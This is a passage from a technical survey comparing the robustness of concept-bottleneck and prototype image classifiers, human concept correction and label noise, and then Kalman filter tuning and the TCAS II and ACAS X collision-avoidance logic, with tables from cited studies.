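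A typical prototype network divides the image into regions and computes a list of features for each one. It measures how similar every region is to each stored prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and takes a weighted sum of these values. Its explanation is that this part of the new image resembles that part of a training image. However, the network measures similarity between features, so two parts that look alike to a person may get a low similarity score.

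### What the bottleneck costs on clean images

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared concept models with a black-box network on CUB, which has photographs of 200 bird species and 112 labelled concepts, and AwA2, which has 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They repeated the tests with only a random quarter of the bird concepts and a random tenth of the animal concepts. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

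| Task | Black box | Basic concept model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all concepts | 71.2% | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| Birds, a quarter of the concepts | 71.4% | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Animals, all concepts | 89.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Animals, a tenth of the concepts | 89.3% | 76.3% | 90.1% |

With a full set of concepts, the basic model was almost as accurate as the black box. With an incomplete set, it lost 13 to 15 percentage points of accuracy because the label predictor had too little information to distinguish the classes. A concept embedding model avoids this loss by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. The extra numbers can carry information about the image that is unrelated to the named concept. The model therefore outperformed the black box in all four tests, but part of its decision does not depend on the concepts that an inspector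 reads.

### A matched test with generated images

Earlier studies disagreed about whether a concept bottleneck makes a network more robust. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that concept models kept more of their accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, while Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that small attacks easily disturbed the predicted concepts. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies and argues that they measured different things. A network's final answer can stay the same while its predicted concepts change, and a network that tolerates one kind of input change may not tolerate another.

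To separate the kinds of change, the researchers used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. A module added to the middle of the generator converts its features into concept scores and back. This let them alter an image in two ways. Adding a little noise to the latent code changes the picture continuously, much as if the generator had drawn a slightly different bird. Flipping a concept, such as a wing colour, from present to absent changes the picture's content directly.

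The study tested a standard classifier and a post-hoc concept model, both built on the same pretrained ResNet-50. It kept only generated images that both models classified the same way and counted a flip whenever an altered image changed a model's answer, so the test measures stability rather than accuracy. The CUB experiment used five samples of 200 images and 15 of the most frequent concepts.

| Change to the image | Standard network: answers flipped | Concept model: answers flipped |
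|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise of 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Latent noise of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise of 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Latent noise of 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The concept model flipped more often in all nine conditions, though never by more than 4.4 percentage points. Each difference was statistically significant on its own, but making nine comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore corrected the p-values with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. Only the difference for five flipped concepts remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.032.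 The other corrected p-values were between 0.07 and 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

The evidence for a difference is weak, but that doesn't show the two models are equally stable. All nine gaps are in the same direction, but they come from the same pair of models, so they aren't nine separate confirmations. The p-values may also be too low, because the five samples came from one pool and could share images.

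A flip can be correct. Many bird species differ in only a few features, so a picture with five altered concepts may show a different species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. Even the latent noise changed about two of the 15 concepts on average at a strength of 0.3 and about four at 0.8. A high flip rate on CUB therefore reflects both fragility and correct responses to a changed bird.

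The number of concepts that changed was a poor guide to how often the answer flipped. Latent noise of 0.5 changed about three concepts on average and flipped the concept model's answer in 88% of images, while directly flipping five concepts changed the answer in 80%. The flip rate followed the size of the change in the model's concept scores more closely. An engineer who monitored only how many concepts had switched from present to absent could therefore miss a growing risk that the answer would change.

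RIVAL-10 has only ten classes and 18 concepts, and it produced almost no flips for either model. Even with ten concepts flipped, the flip rates were 6.2% for the standard network and 6.1% for the concept model. The classes, such as ships and frogs, are so different that the test is too easy to show a difference between the two designs.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Random changes can miss the ones that do most damage. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier vote. The method adds random noise to an input many times, records the classifier's answer each time and returns the most common one. If p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up, no change to the latent code smaller than

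R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.05 × 2.56 ≈ 0.13.

Researchers have to estimate the two probabilities from a sample of 1,000 votes per image, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. It also applies only to the voting version of the classifier, which takes much more computation than producing a single answer.

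The table gives the results on CUB, including PixPNet, a prototype network the study also tested. Accuracy here means agreement with the original answer, and the radius is an average over the images where the vote was clear and matched that answer.

| Noise σ | Standard: accuracy, radius | Concept model: accuracy, radius | PixPNet: accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2%, 0.023 | 97.4%, 0.022 | 95.0%, 0.020 |
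| 0.05 | 88.4%, 0.075 | 84.9%, 0.067 | 88.9%, 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 81.7%, 0.103 | 77.2%, 0.092 | 82.9%, 0.068 |
| 0.30 | 62.4%, 0.126 | 57.1%, 0.118 | 56.2%, 0.084 |

The standard network had the largest guaranteed radius at every noise level, and from σ = 0.05 upwards it also kept more accuracy than the concept model. At the two middle levels, PixPNet's prediction matched its original one slightly more often than the standard network's did, but its radius was clearly smaller, presumably because its votes were closer. Comparing only accuracy would not have shown this difference.

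Smoothing can also guarantee that an answer won't change when some concepts are flipped. It flips each concept at random with a fixed probability and counts how often the model gives each answer. On CUB, the guarantee covered an average of less than 0.01 flipped concepts for both the standard network and the concept model, so hardly any of their answers were guaranteed against even one flip. On RIVAL-10, the average was between one and three concepts, again with little difference between the two models.

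### Attacks in latent space and on concepts

Zhang and colleagues also used a standard automated attack, APGD-CE, which repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They ran it through both the generator and the classifier. One version adjusted the latent code, and the other adjusted the concept scores from which the generator produced the image.

| Attack and strength | Standard: accuracy after attack | Concept model | Standard, smoothed | Concept model, smoothed |
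|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Latent code, 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concepts, 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Concepts, 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The concept model was more robust to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on concepts. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to the bottleneck, which filters out variation unrelated to the concepts but also makes the answer depend heavily on them, so an attacker can target them. If they are right, Rasheed's and Sinha's results could both be correct.

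Random latent noise, which tests average robustness, changed the concept model's predictions slightly more often than the standard network's. A deliberate attack on the same latent code, which tests worst-case robustness, changed the concept model's predictions much less often than the standard network's. Part of this advantage could be an artefact, because the attack has to calculate which direction increases the error, and a bottleneck may make that calculation less useful without making the model harder to fool by other means. An attack that doesn't rely on this calculation would help settle the question. Zhang and colleagues present the attack as a stress test of the whole pipeline, not as a direct comparison of the models.

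Smoothing helped in every case, and under latent attacks it helped the concept model more than the standard network. In the concept version of the test, however, smoothing reduced accuracy even before any attack, to 88.5% for the standard network and 82.5% for the concept model.

### Similar classes and a different feature extractor

RIVAL-10 was too easy to be very informative, so Zhang and colleagues added classes that resembled the original ten. With ten such classes added, latent noise of 0.5 flipped 9.9% of the standard network's answers and 7.4% of the concept model's, the opposite of the result on CUB. From such comparisons, Zhang and colleagues suggest that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar, if the developer chooses the concepts well.

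Their own results with another network cast doubt on this advice. When they repeated the test with DenseNet-161 as the shared feature extractor, the order reversed. The standard DenseNet flipped on 9.1% of images and its concept version on 12.2%. With ten concepts flipped directly, the rates were 14.1% and 22.2%. The direction of the gap between standard and concept models on similar classes therefore depends on the underlying network.

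The guarantees also depended on how similar the added classes were. When each concept had a 10% chance of being flipped, the ResNet-50 concept model had a larger average radius than the standard network if the ten added classes were similar (0.91 concepts against 0.83), but a smaller one if they were dissimilar (0.90 against 0.96).

The choice of concepts also matters. With 18 concepts, the concept version of DenseNet changed its prediction more often than the standard network (38.4% against 35.5%) when ten dissimilar classes were added and ten concepts were flipped. With 27 concepts, it did so less often (10.3% against 14.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that some concepts in a larger set may be redundant, so flipping them does little harm. However, more concepts did not consistently help: on the original RIVAL-10 classes with ResNet-50, the concept model was marginally more stable with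 27 concepts and slightly less stable with 36.

### The prototype network under random changes

The prototype network gave a more consistent result, though in fewer conditions. Zhang and colleagues compared PixPNet with the standard ResNet on 400 generated birds that both models had classified the same way.

| Change to the image | Standard network: answers flipped | PixPNet: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
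| Latent noise of 0.05 | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| Latent noise of 0.10 | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Each concept flipped with probability 0.1 | 34.0% | 36.6% |
| Each concept flipped with probability 0.2 | 54.3% | 57.4% |

PixPNet's answers changed three to five percentage points more often in each case. These tests flipped concepts in the generator, which need not correspond to anything in PixPNet's stored prototypes, so they show how stable its answers are but not whether its explanations remain sensible. A prototype network could keep the right answer while matching the new image to an irrelevant part of a training image. An inspector who relies on the displayed match would need a separate test of whether it remains relevant.

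Guarantees against concept changes were as rare as before. For every network, at most 1.75% of the 400 images had an answer that was both unchanged and certified against a single flipped concept.

### How far the generated images carry over

These results all come from generated pictures of birds, not from ordinary photographs with fog, blur or sensor noise. Small changes to the generator's latent code produce other plausible pictures, but a failing camera produces images that the generator might never produce. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may differ for real inputs outside the generator's range, and that their tests do not replace attacks on the pixels.

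They also tested only post-hoc bottlenecks on unchanged networks, and say that a model trained from the start to predict concepts may behave differently. The comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gives a reason to take this seriously. On CUB, a post-hoc bottleneck's concept scores had a mean AUROC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.90 for a basic model trained on concept labels. The two studies may have set up their post-hoc models differently, but a bottleneck whose scores barely track the named concepts is a poor test of whether reasoning through concepts makes a network robust. It is also a poor basis for inspection, since a reader would see the label "legs" next to a score only weakly related to legs.

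### Why correcting the concepts can stop helping

If a noisy image leads to wrong concept scores, a person may be able to correct them. For example, an expert could still recognise some features in a noisy X-ray and correct the model's scores for those features. This works well in the basic concept model because the label predictor receives only the concept scores. Once a person has corrected them all, the predictor's input is the same as it would have been for a clean image.

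A model with a bypass doesn't have this property. Suppose the pedestrian model's total includes an extra term that the network computes directly from the image. This term stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary images but might reach −4 on a noisy one. If a person then corrects all three concepts to 1, the total without the extra term is −6 + 8 = 2, a probability of 88%. The extra term lowers the total to −2, or 12%, so the answer is still wrong even though all three concepts are correct.

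Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. "Leakage" usually means information that reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts. To test for leakage poisoning, they added salt-and-pepper noise to at most 10% of each test image, turning scattered pixels black or white. They then replaced more and more of the predicted concepts with the correct values.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the basic concept model reached 89% on both clean and noisy images once every concept was correct. The concept embedding model reached about 91% on clean images but only about 75% on noisy ones. The bypass helped on clean images, but it left the model roughly 14 percentage points behind the basic one on noisy images.

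On bird images, with a quarter of the concepts and no corrections, corrupting 5% of the pixels cut the concept embedding model's accuracy from 74% to 24%. The concept layer gave little protection against this kind of corruption, and a person would have to correct many concepts to recover the lost accuracy.

### Closing the bypass when the model is uncertain

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a standard that a concept model should meet on any input. After a person corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those corrected concepts. If it is less accurate, ignoring the image and predicting from the corrections alone would work better.

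Their own design, MixCEM, tries to meet the standard by shrinking the bypass when the model is unsure. It represents each concept by a fixed part, which is the same for every image, plus a part that depends on the image:

fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent part.

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when p is 0.5. The model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part at p = 0.99, 12% at p = 0.7, and none at p = 0.5. The approach works because noisy images tended to make concept predictions less certain.

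On noisy images of animals, corrected MixCEM models with a tenth of the concepts outperformed corrected concept embedding models by up to about 48%. On CelebA, where the models had to identify 256 people from photographs, correcting all six concepts raised MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images from 12% to 63%. The same corrections brought it to 69% on clean images, so noise still lowered its accuracy. MixCEM also fell below the proposed standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to unreliable concept labels in both datasets.

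Without human help, MixCEM was only slightly better than the concept embedding model, scoring 30% compared with 24% when 5% of pixels in the bird images were corrupted. Both scored above 74% on clean images. The gate also fails if the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input, because its entropy stays low and the bypass stays open.

A test of a different kind of shift used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background of each training image reveals the species. A model can learn to recognise the background and then fail when birds appear in front of other scenery. With an incomplete set of concepts, MixCEM did better than the other models, and after full correction it was more than ten percentage points ahead of a close competitor. With the complete set, the best model before any correction was one that used only fixed representations of its concepts, so the background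 could not affect its answer except through those concepts.

In all these tests, the corrections came from the dataset's labels. A real expert would see the same noisy image as the network and would sometimes be wrong or unable to tell. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that an expert can't correct a concept that a shift has made unrecognisable, and that MixCEM may not fully block the bypass. Correction also takes time, which may be acceptable in radiology but not in a vehicle, where the decision whether to brake has to come within a fraction of a second.

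A correction can also leave related concepts inconsistent. Most concept models will still report a dog after a person tells them that the image contains no animal. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange concepts in a hierarchy, so switching off "animal" also switches off everything below it. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, their model reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for a conventional post-hoc bottleneck on the same underlying network. They also report better robustness to corrupted images than conventional concept models. This suggests that how concepts are arranged affects robustness, but a comparison among concept models can't show whether any is as robust as a black box.

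### Wrong concept labels during training

Concept models depend on labels that ordinary classifiers don't need, and people make mistakes when producing them. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such mistakes in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by randomly flipping concept and class labels in the training data. They left the test images unaltered, so the experiment tests the effect of faulty training data, not noisy inputs.

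| Share of training labels altered | Birds: concepts predicted correctly | Birds: species predicted correctly | Animals: kind predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

With 112 concepts, a concept accuracy of 91.6% means about nine wrong concept predictions per bird, compared with four for the model trained on clean labels. Species accuracy fell by about a third. Wrong concept labels alone lowered accuracy almost as much as wrong concept and class labels together. A standard classifier never uses concept labels, so it would have avoided most of this loss.

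The errors were also concentrated in the concepts that most influenced the model's answers. About 23% of the bird concepts were vulnerable, meaning that they lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, the model got these concepts right only 40% of the time, which is below chance, while accuracy on the rest stayed at about 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all vulnerable. An inspector who looked only at average accuracy across all concepts would have missed this.

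Human correction could not fully repair the models trained on noisy labels. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept at test time, the bird model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy. With 20% of training labels flipped it reached 95.7%, and with 40% only 53.1%, below the clean model's accuracy without corrections. Correct concepts were of limited use because the noise had also affected the weights that link concepts to species. For one sparrow, the model gave almost no weight to a grey back, which should have been informative, and a negative weight to an orange upper tail. The models trained on noisy labels were also more sensitive to mistakes in the corrections.

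Park and colleagues reduced the damage with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters at which small changes barely affect the error. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels. The gain is useful but much smaller than the loss caused by the flipped labels. They also recommend correcting the least certain concepts first, because these tend to include the vulnerable ones.

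Random flipping imitates human error only crudely, because people are more likely to disagree about a vague concept than an obvious one, and they may all make the same mistake. Still, readable weights make this kind of fault easier to find. A bird expert could question the negative weight for the sparrow's tail, but would find no such clue in the parameters of a black box.

### The formula on top of the concepts

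Long "and" rules are just as fragile when their conditions come from a neural network. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), models that combined concepts by logical rules did well with few concepts, but their error rates approached 100% on CUB and CIFAR-10, where there were more than 100 concepts. The test images were clean, so the encoder's ordinary mistakes were enough to cause these failures.

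If each of the 112 bird concepts is right 96.5% of the time and errors are independent, all of them will be right together only about 2% of the time. A weighted sum is less sensitive to errors because one wrong concept only shifts the total. De Santis and colleagues found that models using weighted sums or other algebraic formulas still worked with large concept sets and were up to 65 percentage points more accurate than the logical rules.

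The right formula depends on the task. To predict the horizontal position of a pendulum from a picture, De Santis and colleagues let an algorithm search for a formula over the predicted concepts. It found 8 sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle. When the search could use sines and other functions, the average error was 0.46, the same as that of a small neural network used in place of the formula. When the search was limited to addition and subtraction, the lowest error it reached was 3.80. The sine formula had six elements, compared with 706 for the network. It matched the network's accuracy only because the search could use the function that the physics required.

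They also tested corrections on mildly noisy inputs, made by mixing 90% of the original with 10% random noise. On the numerical tasks, the error of the models with searched formulas fell almost to zero as correct concepts replaced the predicted ones. The noise had affected the concepts but not the formula. On classification tasks, among the models whose complete set of formulas a person could read, one with several weighted sums responded best to corrections.

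When that model has several formulas, a separate neural network selects one based on the raw input, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector can't tell why it makes a particular choice. Correcting the concepts does not change the selector's input, so on a badly degraded image it could select the wrong formula even after a person had corrected every concept. A test with corrected concepts should therefore also record which formula was selected.

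## Tracking and avoidance logic with explicit noise models

Most formulas that use a concept network's scores don't adjust for how degraded the image is. Tracking software usually accounts for bad inputs to some extent, because engineers include the expected noise of each reading in its equations. Its inputs are measured variables such as distance, altitude and speed, and the uncertainty comes from sensor noise and unpredictable movements, including those of human operators.

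### One update of a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity by alternating between prediction and correction. Suppose a filter predicts that an obstacle is 100 m away, with an error variance of 4 m². A sensor then reports 106 m, with an error variance of 12 m². The filter calculates a gain,

K = 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25,

and moves its prediction a quarter of the way towards the reading:

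100 + 0.25 × (106 − 100) = 101.5 m.

The variance of the new estimate is (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3 m², lower than that of either the prediction or the reading.

To make the next prediction, the filter moves the estimate forward using the estimated speed and adds variance for movement that its motion model does not capture. If it adds 1 m², the variance returns to 4 m² and the next gain is again 0.25. Moving the estimate forward removes most of the lag of a plain average, as long as the object moves roughly as the model assumes.

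A full filter tracks several quantities at once, so it uses matrices in place of single numbers:

x(t+1) = F x(t) + ω, where ω has covariance Q
z(t) = H x(t) + ν, where ν has covariance R.

Here x is the true state, such as position and velocity, and z is the reading. F describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and H describes how the sensor turns a state into a reading. Q is the noise in the motion and R is the noise in the sensor.

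The accuracy of the estimate and of its computed variance depends heavily on the settings for Q and R. If an engineer wrongly set the sensor variance in the example to 4, the gain would be 0.5 and the estimate 103 m. The true error variance of that estimate is 0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 12 = 4, so it would be no more accurate than the prediction alone. The filter's computed variance would be 2, half the true figure.

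With correct settings, no other method has a lower mean squared error, provided that the motion and the sensor both follow known linear equations and the noise has a constant covariance and is independent from one moment to the next. Real tracking problems usually break at least one of these assumptions, so neural networks could do better there.

### A neural filter against a tuned Kalman filter

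In *Optimization or Architecture*, Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023) describe trying to beat the Kalman filter with a neural network and ending up defending the filter. They were tracking moving targets with a Doppler radar, which measures a target's distance, direction and speed along the line of sight. The filter assumed constant velocity, but the simulated targets turned and accelerated.

Their hybrid neural filter kept the Kalman equations and used a recurrent network, which carries information from one reading to the next, to predict the target's acceleration and the current noise levels. It tracked the targets more accurately than the standard Kalman filter.

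However, the two filters differed in more than their design. Greenberg and colleagues had trained the network to reduce tracking error, whereas they had set Q and R in the standard way, by measuring the noise in training data for which they knew the true positions. They therefore gave the Kalman filter the same treatment as the network, using gradient descent to find the Q and R that minimise

Σ (estimated position − true position)².

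To keep Q and R valid covariance matrices during this search, the method writes each one as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. The state has six numbers and each reading has four, so the search adjusts only 31 values, 21 for Q and 10 for R.

The optimised Kalman filter had lower errors than the neural one, both on targets that turned and on targets that only changed speed. Its errors were also lower when the test targets accelerated about half or twice as hard as the training targets. The network's apparent advantage had come entirely from how its parameters were set, rather than from its greater flexibility.

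Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay (2021) give an earlier account of the same work in *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter*. They used 1,500 simulated examples of each type of target for training and 1,000 for testing. The table gives mean squared errors for two kinds of Kalman filter. One of them, the extended Kalman filter, approximates a curved relationship between state and reading with a straight line near the current estimate.

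| Simulated targets | Standard filter | Standard, optimised | Extended filter | Extended, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified radar, constant velocity | 151.7 | 84.2 | 92.8 | 79.4 |
| Constant velocity, far from the radar | 90.2 | 90.0 | 102.5 | 99.7 |
| Changes of speed | 107.5 | 101.6 | 110.0 | 107.0 |
| Changes of speed and turns | 125.9 | 118.8 | 135.8 | 121.9 |

Optimisation cut the standard filter's error on the simplified radar by 44%, but this overstates its benefit, because switching to an extended filter without optimisation would have cut the error by 39%. On the most realistic targets, in the last row, optimisation reduced the standard filter's error by about 6%. The neural filter's error lay between those of the standard and optimised filters, so its original advantage over the standard filter must have been even smaller on targets like those in training.

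Optimisation also made the choice of filter less important. Greenberg and colleagues tried four variants on the turning targets, with errors ranging from 125.9 to 149.3 before optimisation and from 117.9 to 121.9 after it.

### Why measuring the noise was not enough

In the simplified radar problem, only one assumption fails. A Doppler reading gives the speed along the line of sight, but the filter has only a noisy estimate of that line's direction. For a target crossing at 200 m/s, a direction error of 2° shifts the expected reading by about 7 m/s, which is more than the error a sensor with a standard deviation of 5 m/s would usually add.

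Measuring the sensor's noise does not capture this extra error, which grows with the target's speed. The optimisation compensated by raising the noise setting for speed about thirteenfold relative to the setting for position, although the algorithm had no description of the problem.

Greenberg and colleagues gave one variant the true covariance of the radar noise, but its error on turning targets was still 139.3, compared with 117.9 after optimisation. More training data increased the standard method's errors on these targets, because its estimates moved closer to values that were not the best settings.

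In another task, a simulated car estimated its own position from laser measurements of a landmark. This time the optimisation lowered the noise settings, and it cut the mean squared error by 10% according to the 2023 paper, or 14.9% according to the 2021 one. A simplified version of the task shows why lower settings can help. Suppose the sensor's error lies entirely along the line of sight, with variance r₀. Averaged over all directions, the measured variance is r₀/2 on each axis, but the best constant setting is

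r = p r₀/(2p + r₀),

where p is the variance of the prediction. With p = 4 and r₀ = 12, measuring the noise gives a setting of 6, while the best setting is 2.4. The gain rises from 0.40 to about 0.63.

The optimised settings are harder to inspect in one respect. An inspector can compare a measured noise variance with the manufacturer's data sheet, but an optimised value also compensates for turns, approximations and anything else the equations leave out. Greenberg and colleagues accept that the settings lose their independent physical meaning. The equations stay the same, though, so an inspector can still calculate how much weight the filter gives to each reading, and the filter runs at the same speed as the original.

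### How far the result reaches

A version of the network that also predicted how the sensor turns a state into a reading had a lower error than the optimised Kalman filter on targets that changed speed without turning, so these experiments do not show that neural filters are unnecessary. But this version's estimates of its own uncertainty were far worse, and it did badly on turning targets with lower accelerations than those in training. A safety engineer may need the uncertainty as much as the position, for instance to decide how much room to leave around an obstacle.

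The method also needs training data with true positions, which might come from GPS, controlled trials or simulation. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best settings, but the optimised filter had a lower error in all 20 combinations of target type and filter variant. It did so with as few as 20 training trajectories. When Greenberg and colleagues trained on one type of target and tested on another, the optimised filter usually did better and was never much worse.

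In a test on real video, the error in predicting where pedestrians would be in the next frame fell by 18%. The test used 1,117 trajectories for training and 1,208 from a separate video for evaluation. The filter received each pedestrian's true position in every frame, so the test covers unpredictable movement but not missed or misplaced detections.

Greenberg and colleagues list ten studies in which a neural network beat a Kalman filter that nobody had optimised to the same extent. Researchers set the filter's parameters by measuring noise in three of the studies, used rules of thumb in another three, and did not report their method in three more. The tenth study discussed how sensitive the filter is to its settings and recommended a trained network, without considering training the filter. One of the ten introduced KalmanNet, a well-known hybrid of a network and a Kalman filter. The networks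 may still be better, but these comparisons cannot establish that.

### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

A tracker only estimates where things are. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system needs further logic to decide what the pilot should do, and aviation has both a rule-based and an optimised version of that logic.

The rule-based one is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), which large passenger aircraft carry worldwide. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out each one's distance, altitude and bearing from the replies. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes what TCAS II does next.

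The system extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest and the distance between them at that point. If both estimates are below set thresholds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "level off". The time threshold rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left, which is below the high-altitude threshold.

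TCAS II chooses the instruction by calculating the separation that would result if the pilot climbed or descended. It assumes the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. A level aircraft told to climb at 1,500 ft/min would be about 590 ft higher after 30 seconds. The system picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange messages to avoid sending both aircraft the same way.

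If the pilot took 10 seconds to react, the gain in height would be only about 460 ft. The assumptions of straight-line flight and a standard pilot response can therefore fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew descended as an air traffic controller had told them to, although TCAS II had told them to climb. The other crew followed their TCAS II instruction to descend, and the logic did not reverse it. Developers later added a rule for this situation.

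Engineers similarly added many of the system's rules to deal with noisy sensors, variable pilots and encounters with several aircraft. The full set of rules is much harder to follow than the outline above. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes.

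### How ACAS X computes its table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its developers specify a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, along with a set of penalties. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and small for an alert, with further penalties for reversing an instruction or asking for a steeper climb.

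An algorithm called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation s and each possible advisory a, it calculates

cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the situation one second later will be s′, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from there onwards. The advisory with the lowest total is the best one for s. Once the algorithm has done this for every situation one second before the possible collision, it moves back another second.

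Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. In one situation, staying silent leads to a near-collision 5% of the time, for an expected penalty of 50. Advising a climb reduces the chance to 1%, for an expected penalty of 20 (10 for the alert and 10 for the remaining risk), so the system should advise a climb. In a safer situation, the chance of a near-collision might be 0.8% with silence and 0.1% with a climb. The expected penalties are then 8 for silence and 11 for advising a climb, so the system should stay silent.

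In the 2012 version, a desktop computer could do the whole calculation in about 10 minutes, and the resulting table took up about 300 MB. In flight, the system only has to look up the answer once a second.

TCAS II uses a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position, whereas ACAS X accounts for sensor noise by keeping a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a weight. Suppose 70% of the weight is on the safer situation above and 30% on the dangerous one. Silence then has an average cost of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 50 = 20.6, and a climb has an average cost of 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 20 = 13.7. ACAS X therefore advises a climb, even though silence has the lower cost in the more likely situation.

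The optimisation also produced behaviour that surprised TCAS specialists. If two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it can be better to wait a moment to see which ends up higher, but TCAS II has no such delay.

People still shape the result by choosing the costs. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months. The first three versions of the table gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive alerts that tell a level aircraft to climb or descend. The developers then raised the general cost of alerts and added a cost that increased with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates.

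ACAS X can show what happens when an algorithm fits decisions very closely to a set of assumptions and the real situation differs from them, a risk that trained models share. It cannot show how learned perception performs in fog or on unfamiliar objects, because it does not process images and was not trained on recorded examples with correct answers.

### Early simulations of risk and alerts

Developers measure safety with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision when aircraft use the avoidance system divided by the probability when they don't. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft pass within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally.

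In the 2012 simulations, the risk ratio was 8.96% for TCAS and 4.80% for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46%. In 2013, with standard models of sensor noise and pilot response, Holland and colleagues found 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. The TCAS ratio was more than twice as high in the first study as in the second, so these ratios depend heavily on the test setup and are only comparable within a study.

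A collision-avoidance system can also cause a near-collision. In the 2013 tests, such cases contributed 1.62 percentage points to the risk ratio for TCAS and 0.81 for ACAS X. ACAS X gave about half as many alerts overall as TCAS and 28% fewer disruptive ones.

Reducing alerts matters because more than 80% of TCAS alerts in American data came during normal operations. Half of all alerts involved two aircraft with a planned vertical gap of 500 ft. In simulations of these encounters, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that TCAS issued 42,079 alerts and ACAS X issued 18,598.

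ACAS X did worse when aircraft approached parallel runways, giving 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The developers had not included parallel approaches in the model, so the optimised table produced alerts for aircraft on routine neighbouring paths. They later made a separate table for this procedure. This was clearly distribution shift in a system with no learned perception, and the developers could trace it to an omission in a model they had written themselves.

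### Sensor errors that change the advice

All of these results came from the team that developed ACAS X. At the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, Stroeve tested a development version of ACAS Xa, the variant for large airliners, against TCAS II (*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, 2023). The study used sets of 50,000 artificial encounters at about 12,000 ft and gave both systems the same sensor information.

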